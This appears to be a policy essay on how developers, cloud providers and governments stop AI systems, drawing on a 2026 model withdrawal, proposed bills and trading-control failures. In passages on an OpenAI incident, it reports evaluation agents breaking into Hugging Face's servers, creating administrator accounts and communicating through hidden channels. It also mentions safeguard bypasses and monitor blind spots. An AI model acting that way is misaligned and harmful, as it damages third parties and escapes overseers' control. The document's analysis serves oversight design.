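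Most of this evidence comes through Anthropic, but it is specific and other people can check it, whereas the government published nothing comparable. Anthropic has the better case on how serious this one bypass was. The government's more reasonable worry was that a worse bypass might follow one found within two days of release. Anthropic concedes that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, but if that were enough to justify a withdrawal, officials could withdraw any advanced model on the market.

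It is harder to see why the order included Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model without Fable's safeguards. The administration already had a grievance about Mythos, having threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to it. Anthropic's side says it cut off the customer, a global telecoms company, without needing a threat. The incident helps to explain why officials used export controls, but it was a reason to check the list of Mythos customers and had nothing to do with the public's use of Fable.

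### A cloud between a developer and a government

Because Anthropic obeyed the order, the cloud providers avoided a difficult choice. If Anthropic had instead told Amazon, Microsoft and Google to keep serving the models while it fought the order in court, they would have faced some legal risk of their own. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but export rules also forbid others to knowingly assist in a violation. An order under the FRONTIER Act would probably bind cloud providers too, while the AI Kill Switch Act would leave that question open.

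A cloud provider in this position should obey a written order that appears lawful, even if the developer objects, but should do no more than the order requires. It should also keep the weights, the logs and customers' unfinished work, so that it can restore the service if the developer wins its challenge. The developer knows the model and is better placed than the provider to contest the evidence. This policy makes the provider act for the government for as long as a bad order remains in force, which is a good reason to insist on quick access to a judge.

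If an official phones a cloud provider instead of sending a written order, the provider should ask for the order in writing unless it can see harm in progress on its own servers. Had an official called Microsoft at 1 p.m. on 12 June with the same 90-minute deadline, Microsoft could perhaps have found a contract clause that allowed a suspension, but it would have been making the decision itself, on the official's word and without seeing any evidence. Asking for a written order may be hard in practice for a company with large government contracts. One person told Axios that the June letter had in effect created a licensing regime, because companies would not want to cross the White House. On 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an order.

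Governments may also want a system to keep running. Anderson, Frazier and colleagues discuss one case in *Rational Security* (2026). The civil rights organisation NAACP sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it had built dozens of gas turbines to power a Mississippi data centre without the necessary air permits. The Justice Department intervened to defeat the suit, arguing in part that the armed forces depend on xAI's Grok model and that switching off the turbines would therefore endanger the country. The dispute was about pollution, but the government might make the same argument against a developer that wanted to withdraw a model the military uses.

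If a developer withdraws a model over a government's objections, the cloud provider should comply with the developer's decision. An official's opinion that a model is safe does not entitle a cloud provider to run someone else's property, and neither of the July bills would let an official order a developer to keep a model in service.

### One federal route or several

The two bills also differ on what happens when more than one part of the government wants to act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could create a second way only by expressly referring to that section. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference and no provision making its own powers exclusive.

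If Congress passed both bills as they stood in July, a developer would have a stronger argument against a Homeland Security order when the danger was greater. If a model merely hid its actions from its monitor, Homeland Security could stop it without any conflict with the FRONTIER Act. But if the model was also about to disable a power grid, the developer could argue that this was an imminent catastrophic risk, that only Commerce could act on it, and that the Homeland Security order was void. Adding one sentence to the Kill Switch Act would fix this.

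The advantages of exclusivity are that a company would have one set of conditions to meet and one place to appeal, and officials could not choose the law with the weakest protections. The clause might prevent orders like the one in June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed that order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

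But the clause probably would not have prevented the June withdrawal. It covers restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, and the June letter was based on emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary who found the FRONTIER Act's hearings inconvenient could write the same letter. To prevent that, the clause would have to cover any federal order that effectively suspends a frontier model, whatever the stated reason, with exceptions for ordinary law enforcement.

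A sole route also depends on one official's willingness to use it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but could not stop anything itself. If the Secretary disagreed or did nothing, no other federal official could act on that risk.

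### Any one may stop, or two must agree

A simple calculation helps show what is lost when only one authority can stop a system. Suppose four authorities can each stop it: its developer, a compute provider and two government agencies. Each has a 2 per cent chance of stopping the system when no stop is needed, and a 30 per cent chance of failing to stop it when one is. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the four err independently.

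If any one of them may stop the system, the chance that all four correctly hold back is 0.98⁴, or 92.2 per cent, which leaves a 7.8 per cent chance of a wrongful stop. They miss a needed stop only if all four fail to act, and the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent.

If two of the four authorities must agree, none can stop the system alone, whether rightly or wrongly. The chance that exactly one makes a mistaken decision to stop is 4 × 0.02 × 0.98³, or 7.5 per cent, so wrongful stops fall by that amount to 0.2 per cent. Missed stops rise by 7.6 percentage points, because the chance that exactly one authority correctly decides to stop is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³.

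| Rule | Wrongful stop when none is needed | Missed stop when one is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single authority decides | 2% | 30% |
| Any one of four may stop | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of four must agree | 0.2% | 8.4% |
| Three of four must agree | 0.003% | 34.8% |

On these numbers, two-of-four produces fewer wrongful stops and fewer missed ones than a single authority, which is an argument against giving one official sole power to order a stop. Compared with two-of-four, any-one adds about 7.5 percentage points of wrongful stops and removes about 7.6 points of missed ones, so the choice between them depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, any-one is the better rule only when a missed stop does at least about 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one. That is easy to believe of a model that might help someone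 start an epidemic, but not of one that can find software flaws its competitors can also find.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the weakness of any-one rules in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a well-meaning group in which each person can take some step on behalf of everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each person estimates the value of the step with some error. If anyone may act alone, the person with the most favourable estimate decides for the group, and that person is likely to have overestimated. The larger the group, the more often somebody takes a step that most members rightly think is a bad idea. They point out that the same problem occurs in reverse when any one member can spoil a joint project.

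Because of the curse, the most alarmed layer decides whether to stop a model. In June 2026 that was the government, or Amazon before it. But one developer can also release a model alone, and the curse makes the most confident developer the likeliest to do so. Letting any one layer stop a model partly offsets letting any one developer release one, so the 7.8 per cent is not pure loss.

Real authorities do not make their mistakes independently. Amazon, five or more other companies and the Commerce Department all seemed to share a concern on 12 June, but they may not have reached it separately. Commerce acted after Amazon's report, and if the other companies had heard about the same report, their calls added nothing to it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one misleading report leads all four authorities to err at once, and the rest of each authority's 2 per cent error is independent.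 Wrongful stops under the two-of-four rule then rise from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent, and the rule loses nearly half of its advantage over a single authority.

Shared failures increase missed stops even more. In July 2026, giving more people the authority to stop OpenAI's agents would not have stopped them in time, because nobody had connected the attack to OpenAI. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all four authorities lack such information at once, and each still fails 30 per cent of the time overall. If any one authority could order a stop, they would miss 10.2 per cent of needed stops, compared with 0.8 per cent if their failures were independent. If two had to agree, they would miss 13.3 per cent. Adding another source of information would then help much more than giving another agency the power to order a stop.

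Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this situation share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts alone. That would have helped on 12 June, when officials gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally and the company had to infer which report had prompted the order. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on the first of these. A shared scale would reduce disputes, but any error in it would affect every layer that uses it.

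The calculation also holds only if each authority can stop the whole system, and a single cloud provider usually cannot. A rule that lets any one authority stop the system therefore offers less protection than the table shows, unless the authority that acts is the developer or a government that the developer obeys.

The need for speed is a reason to combine the rules. One authority could stop a system for, say, three days, and a second would have to agree before the stop continued. Wrongful stops would still be fairly common but short, and the second authority would have three more days of evidence when it decided. But if only one authority recognised a real emergency, the system would restart on the fourth day. The FRONTIER Act has both stages, but the same Secretary issues the provisional and final orders.

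### How a stop ends

The June order had no end date and no publicly known conditions for lifting it. Commerce ended it in stages. The letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to Anthropic's foreign staff and, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, to over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed barred. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. A further letter on 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned on 1 July.

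By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The classifier dealt with the fault that Amazon had reported, but the promises went well beyond it. Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of work it was already doing, and they may well be good policy. But a company losing customers every day under an open-ended order is in a poor position to refuse, and an official could use the same pressure to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

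The FRONTIER Act would limit that pressure. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, so a company could face up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding to renew. The Secretary would also have to lift an order once the company had met its conditions or the risk had passed. These time limits are long for this industry, however. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under the Act a single provisional order could have covered them, and no court could have reviewed that order except on constitutional grounds.

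The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders and does not require anyone to lift them or to state conditions. If a company took three months to fix the fault, its deadlines for appealing to the Secretary and to a court would both have passed. The Secretary could still lift the order, but the bill does not specify when, and it provides no procedure for showing that the danger is over. An expiry date with renewal on fresh evidence would add little burden, since an official who still had good reason for the stop could renew it.

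When several layers have stopped the same system, each should be able to lift only its own stop. The Commerce letter of 30 June allowed Anthropic to resume but did not require it to, and the letter did not restore the copies in other companies' clouds. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and said it would re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as it could. GitHub had Fable running again that day, according to a post copied by TraeAI (2026). The Japanese company Classmethod was already testing it on Bedrock, as described in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

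Microsoft was separately keeping its own employees off Fable on 10 June, two days before the government acted, while lawyers studied Anthropic's requirement to store prompts and answers for 30 days, according to Goargula AI News' *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its customers could still use the model. Commerce's decisions about foreign nationals could not resolve Microsoft's concern about data storage, so the company could keep its restriction after 30 June.

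Under this rule, any layer can stop a system, but all of them must be satisfied before it fully resumes. This is right if restarting too early is the more dangerous mistake. It also guards against the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic layer cannot restart the system alone. But a safe system can stay off indefinitely if a layer forgets its stop or stubbornly refuses to lift it. Stops imposed from outside should therefore expire unless renewed, while a developer's own stop should last until the developer lifts it.

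Whoever lifts a stop also needs to know why the other layers ordered theirs. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 after repairing a broken service, without understanding that its agents had been using that service to communicate. When several companies and agencies are involved, the person who approves the restart is even less likely to know about the original problem, unless each stop comes with a written reason that the other layers can read.

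## When one layer relies on another to stop

An AI system can also keep running because each layer expects another to stop it. Extra layers then add less safety than you might expect from their number, and occasionally they reduce it.

### What another layer is worth

Suppose a developer, a compute provider and a regulator each miss 10 per cent of dangerous events, and any one of them could stop the system if it noticed. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given event is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent.

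Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, which makes all three layers miss the same 1 per cent of events. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of events in total, so it misses about 9.1 per cent of the remaining events for its own reasons. The chance that all three miss one of those remaining events is about 0.075 per cent. Overall, about 1.1 per cent of events get past all three layers, more than ten times as many as if the layers were independent.

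| Number of layers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of each layer's misses are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The figures are invented, but any number of layers will still miss the events that the shared cause hides from all of them. Here a fourth layer barely helps, while halving the number of events hidden by the shared cause would cut the share that three layers miss to 0.59 per cent.

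In AI, the layers are most likely to fail together because they all rely on the developer's evidence. A regulator reads the developer's risk report, a compute provider waits for the developer's warning, and a deployer watches for the problems listed in the developer's instructions. If the developer's tests missed a dangerous ability, all three will probably miss it too.

Monitoring software can be another shared cause of failure, because several layers may use the same AI model to check an agent's work. Even different models can share a blind spot. Perez rechecked 24 incidents that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex had classified the same way, and he changed the classification of five because both models had made the same mistake. He had deliberately picked hard cases, so the models' usual error rate is probably lower.

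### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

The first is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Adding a guard can introduce such a fault. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for the attackers, and one traitor is enough to let them in, the chance of having a traitor is 9.6 per cent in a force of ten and 18.2 per cent in a force of twenty. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it gives an outside monitor a copy of a model's weights, because thieves then have another place to steal them from.

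Sagan's second reason is shirking, which happens when people make less effort because they think someone else will act. Perez describes a possible example from February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator near Boston and became trapped at the bottom, with his shirt tightening around his neck. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Some riders may not have noticed the button or understood the danger. Bystanders often do help, and Perez cites research on security footage which found that at least one stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But giving everyone the power to stop a machine does not make any particular person responsible for stopping it.

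The third reason, which Sagan calls overcompensation, is that people take more risk because they have a backup. The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster of 2013 shows the danger of depending on a backup, whether or not the engineer took more risk because of it. He parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town and set too few hand brakes to hold it without help from the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. They did not know that this left no locomotive supplying the air brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

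In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons. Common-cause failure could make a larger force less secure, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how guards behave, but they suggest that a company worried about all three problems should address common-cause failure first.

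Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument applies beyond nuclear sites, to any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Guards differ from spare parts because each guard's behaviour depends on the others, and the same is true of companies that share responsibility for an AI system.

### What a broker may delegate

In US share trading, the market access rule guards against this kind of reliance by requiring brokers to keep their risk controls under their "direct and exclusive control". The SEC staff's guidance, which draws on the release that adopted the rule, explains what a broker may delegate.

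The broker must always keep control of its financial checks, which include credit and capital limits and filters for mistaken orders. It must be able to monitor them directly, and nobody else may adjust them, not even a sister company. A broker that sends a bad order to the exchange has broken the rule, even if it then successfully cancels the order.

The broker has more freedom with regulatory checks, such as whether a customer may trade a particular share. It can assign some of these to another broker that is its customer, if the other broker knows the end customer better and is not trading for itself. The two must sign a contract that specifies each check. The first broker must investigate the other beforehand and review its work regularly, and it remains responsible if the checks fail. The SEC staff thought existing contracts between brokers were probably too vague.

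If a broker uses outside software to check a customer's orders, the supplier must be independent of that customer. As a backup, the broker may add safeguards it does not control, such as an exchange's kill switch, but it cannot count them towards the checks the rule requires.

Separate checks must also keep the combined total within the overall limit. Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit limit of $100 million across four exchanges. If the broker programs a $100 million limit into each exchange's software, the customer could run up $400 million. Setting the limit at $25 million per exchange would keep the total within $100 million, but the customer could not trade $40 million on one exchange even if the other three limits were unused. A central counter would avoid both problems, but only if it received every order in time.

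### Whether brokers really stopped relying on exchanges

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), by Carol Clark, draws on the bank's interviews with more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses (which settle trades) and technology suppliers. Some brokers relied solely on the exchanges' checks, although some exchanges' checks could let mistaken orders through. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies because each check slowed their orders down.

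Algorithms had gone out of control at two of the four brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, and every exchange. When one trading firm fixed the cause of its first runaway algorithm, it introduced a bug that caused its second. An exchange told the researchers that it could spot a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly.

At times nobody could see a trading firm's total exposure. A firm might use several brokers, exchanges and clearing houses, and each saw only its own share of the trades. Some exchanges reported completed trades almost instantly and others only at the end of the day, so even the firm might not know its position.

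Clark does not say how many brokers relied on exchanges, and the firms were describing their own practices. Some may have been within the law, because the sample included futures brokers and the SEC's rule does not cover futures. But some firms still rely on exchanges more than fifteen years after the SEC adopted the rule, which was meant to end the practice. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 report on inspections, lists firms that used an exchange's or supplier's tools without understanding how they worked. Some had let an exchange set their financial limits.

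### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trading error at Citigroup's London broker shows how a mistake can pass through a long series of controls. The firm's two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each fined it and published a detailed account titled *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA regulates firms' conduct in the market, and the PRA regulates their financial soundness.

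On the morning of a bank holiday, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

| Stage | What happened | Value still able to proceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order entry | The trader created orders for 349 shares | $444 billion |
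| Blocks the trader could not override | The system stopped 58 orders that were too large | $196 billion |
| Warnings the trader could override | The trader dismissed them and clicked "OK" on a final confirmation | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | The algorithm's system rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Four controls suspended 242 orders | $24.6 billion |
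| Cancellation, 14 minutes after the order | The trader cancelled what was left | None; Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion |

Although more than 99 per cent of the mistaken order never reached the market, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The controls were only part of the reason the sales were limited. The algorithm was also designed to spread the order over the whole day, which gave the trader more time to notice the mistake than faster selling would have.

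One missing data feed weakened two of the checks. Without the feed, the system used a price of minus one, so the box that normally showed an order's value showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected. A separate warning for any set of orders worth more than $100 million in total did appear, but it stated only that the value could not be found, and it was at the bottom of a list of 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible at a time. The missing feed does not explain everything, since other boxes showed the right value and the final confirmation gave a total of about $196 billion.

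According to the FCA, a block on the total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the firm had never installed it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had loosened that control's limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

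The people meant to catch what the software missed also failed to stop the order. The team that monitored the firm's own orders was on leave, and the team covering for it normally watched clients' orders. The covering team did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. While the market was falling, they called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A third team used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the error by chance, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly.

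The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Citigroup's own auditors had warned in 2018 of "over reliance on partially mitigating controls" on the same desk. This may not be a case of overcompensation, because neither regulator reports that the trader dismissed the warnings believing a later control would catch a mistake. But it shows that a firm can control every safeguard itself and still leave gaps between them. Those gaps would be harder to find in AI, where the safeguards belong to different companies and nobody can require them all to take part in a test.

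### A duty to suspend under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duty to stop. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions of its provider, usually the company that developed it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority.

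This duty depends heavily on the quality of the instructions. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and the system underestimates how ill children are. If the provider's instructions only require monthly checks of its accuracy on adults, the hospital could follow them perfectly and find nothing wrong. If the instructions prohibited using the system on children, a hospital that did so anyway could argue that it had no duty to suspend use under Article 26(5), because the danger came from ignoring the instructions. It would still have broken a separate duty to follow them.

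Suppose a nurse at one hospital notices the problem, and the hospital suspends the system and sends the required notices. The provider must then investigate the risk and inform the authority. If the provider has reason to believe the system breaks the Act, it must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the other hospitals. But if the provider concludes that the system is risky yet complies with the Act, these provisions do not expressly require it to warn the other hospitals.

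A second hospital that does receive a warning doesn't have to reply. The provider must tell the authority what corrective action it has taken, but nobody has to confirm that the system is off in every hospital. The authority may assume the provider is checking, while the provider assumes the hospitals have read its email. Citigroup's monitoring teams had a similar problem inside one company.

Older industries have dealt with silence better. Perez found a good example in the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. If a train stopped on the line, its guard walked back and placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

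The person who raises an alarm also needs to know that someone has received it. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that the driver had received it.

A regulator can also demand proof that a company has obeyed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete AI models it had built with users' face data and to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The AI Act could require a similar statement from each deployer after a recall, but a dangerous system would need to be shut off long before the statement arrived.

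### What 1,213 AI incidents suggest

Perez's study of past incidents helps show whether AI systems keep running because someone failed to use a stop or because no usable stop exists. He started with 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses dating from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules, and two language models independently classified the other 1,400. After he excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

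Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Apart from the stops by agencies, courts and built-in switches, developers and other private organisations made 76 by their own decision, and platforms or cloud companies made 34 by cutting off a service.

For each of the 972 cases, Perez also recorded whether somebody could have stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technical means in 126.

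The figures vary widely by type of harm and by how autonomous the system was. Among incidents where something was missing, it was authority in 92 per cent of those involving economic harm but only 20 per cent of those involving physical harm, and in 87 per cent of those involving systems with little autonomy but only 14 per cent of those involving agents.

Shirking could explain only the 340 unused stops, because in those cases somebody had both the means and the authority to act. But Perez did not code why nobody did. Some of the people who could have stopped a system may never have heard about the harm, and others may have known and accepted it. The study shows that available stops often go unused, but not how often this happened because people relied on another party to act.

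Its other results also need some caution. People are less likely to report a system that someone stopped quietly before it did harm, so the true share of dangerous systems that get stopped is probably higher than 20 per cent. The models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance.

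The split between authority and technical means is the least secure result. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority because he thought they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But he acknowledged that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher could reasonably classify many of these cases as technical. The finding about agents depends less on this choice, but that finding is based on only 35 systems.

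### A no-reliance rule for AI

A no-reliance rule for AI would let each layer use the others' evidence and tools but require each to have its own working way to stop an AI system. Perez's proposals already include part of this rule, a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where somebody could halt it.

The retailer whose restocking agent kept placing the same order would need a way to cancel the agent's passwords and a spending limit, set at its bank or in its ordering system, that the agent cannot change. It could not rely on the developer's safety filters alone. The developer would have to watch for dangerous behaviour without assuming that every customer has set a spending limit. The cloud company would need a tested way to isolate the agent, ideally without shutting down the retailer's tills.

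Each layer would also need some evidence from outside the layer it is checking. The retailer has its bank statements, and a cloud company can check for unusual network traffic and take complaints from victims. A regulator needs its own tests or those of independent evaluators. Perez would give both regulators and evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. That right would help only if they examined the evidence themselves instead of reading the developer's summary.

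A small deployer could hire a specialist to monitor its agent, much as a broker can use outside software. The contract would specify what the specialist checks and who answers an alarm at night, but the deployer would remain responsible. The rule should also require anyone asked to stop a system to confirm within a fixed time that it is off. If no confirmation arrived, the next layer would act. The layers would have to rehearse this together, because separate tests can miss the gaps between them, as Citigroup's tests missed the gaps between its systems.

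A broker has exclusive control of the limits it sets, and an AI developer should likewise have exclusive control of its own monitor's settings, so that a customer cannot weaken them. But no layer should have exclusive control over whether the system runs, because the other layers would then be unable to stop it themselves.

More independent stops would mean more mistaken ones. If three layers each stop the AI by mistake 2 per cent of the time, at least one will do so 5.9 per cent of the time. If two of the layers only repeat the developer's judgement, the three together miss the same 10 per cent of dangerous events as the developer alone. If those two use their own evidence, the three would miss about 1.1 per cent, given the small shared cause assumed earlier. That reduction is worth the extra mistaken stops for an agent that can break into other companies' computers, but probably not for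 a chatbot that recommends films.

Monitoring would be the largest running cost. If a developer, a deployer and a compute provider each monitored as heavily as OpenAI does, they would together use about 60 per cent as much computing as the inference they were checking. More companies would also read customers' private data, and cloud companies would have to break their promise not to look at it. Firms would be tempted to skip checks that caused delays, as happened in high-speed trading.

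A cheaper version would require every layer to have its own way to stop the agent, but not to read everything the agent does. Spending limits, revocable passwords and records of network traffic cost far less than a second AI model reading every step. These measures would miss subtler dangers, such as an agent slowly corrupting a company's records, so the most capable agents would still need at least one monitor that reads everything they do and that the developer does not run.

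## Triggers and speed

A layer with its own evidence and its own way to stop an agent can still act too late. After the harm starts, somebody has to detect the problem, decide to stop the system, send an order the recipient can trust, carry it out, and confirm that the system is off. When a share index crosses a trigger point, software does nearly all of this in seconds, but with AI, single steps have taken hours or days.

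### Where the time goes

Detection was the slowest step in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents had been active on Hugging Face's servers for eight days before an alert on 19 July 2026 prompted OpenAI to act. A developer can detect harm quickly only if it monitors an agent's work as it happens. A compute provider may have to wait for a victim to complain, and a government usually waits for a report from the company.

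Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner but did not know whose agents were behind it. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Tracing the attack took four days, but the two companies made the connection within a day of comparing records.

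Even a prompt alert does not guarantee a decision to stop. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since made pausing the default if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, but the alert may take up to 30 minutes to reach them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

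A pause after one hour would probably have prevented most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. An hour is still a long time for an agent. A program that the agents left on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds, or 720 times an hour.

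Deciding takes longer when more organisations are involved. A cloud company has to check its contract and perhaps give its customer notice. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order would have to wait while three parts of the government consulted each other. The order then has to reach someone who can act on it and believes it is genuine.

How long a stop takes depends on its scope and on preparation. A company can cancel one agent's password in seconds. In July, OpenAI had no single control that could halt all evaluations of a given type, although it is now building one. Its staff had to disable 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts they had created. If an AI system is running on unidentified machines, someone must find them first, which Barnett and colleagues warn could be effectively impossible.

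Some of the delay is unavoidable. Perez compares it to a train's braking distance, which no law can shorten, although a law can set a speed limit that keeps the distance safe. Similarly, a developer could cap how many actions an agent may take each minute, to limit the harm it can do before someone stops it.

It is easy to neglect confirming that a shutdown is complete, because the emergency seems to be over. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work using the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

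### What a minute is worth

The simplest estimate of the damage is the rate of harm multiplied by the time to stop:

damage = rate of harm × time to stop

Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved roughly $410 million. It might have saved more, because losses were probably lower before Knight's attempted repair spread the fault from one server to all eight.

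Harm from AI agents could grow much faster than it does in this formula. An agent that breaks into one server can use it to reach others, and can share what it learns with other agents. If Knight had still lost $460 million in 45 minutes, but the rate of loss had doubled every five minutes, its total loss after *t* minutes would have been about $0.9 million × (2^(*t*/5) − 1).

| Time of the stop | Loss at an even rate | Loss if the rate doubles every five minutes |
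| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $0.9 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $6 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $57 million |
| 40 minutes | $409 million | $230 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |
| 60 minutes | $613 million | $3.7 billion |

If Knight's loss had doubled every five minutes, half of it would have come in the last five of the 45 minutes, and another 15 minutes would have multiplied it by eight. The early losses would also have been small enough to overlook. After 15 minutes Knight would have lost $6 million, less than in its 2011 accident, and a manager might reasonably have wanted more evidence before disconnecting the firm from the market.

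An intrusion's exponential growth slows once the agents have reached every server they can, and a stop after that point prevents less harm. Some harm also happens all at once. If a model gives someone working instructions for making a dangerous virus, that person still has them when the model is switched off a minute later. Only blocking the answer before it is sent would help.

### Deadlines for reporting and deadlines for stopping

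The AI times below range from an instant to more than two weeks, compared with 45 minutes for the whole of Knight's failure.

| Process | Time taken or allowed | What happens by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated blocking | Usually an instant | The software refuses the request or action |
| OpenAI's rule for severe alerts | 30 minutes to alert staff, then 30 to rule out a false alarm | Staff pause the activity |
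| Withdrawal of Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5 hours from the written order, about 9 from the phone call | Users lose access |
| Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion | 4 days from public disclosure | OpenAI links the attack to its agents |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | The developer reports the incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider reports the incident |
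| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | The company reports the incident |

The legal limits in the last three rows are all deadlines for reporting, so a company could meet them and leave the system running. The fifteen-day deadline is 480 times as long as Knight's failure lasted.

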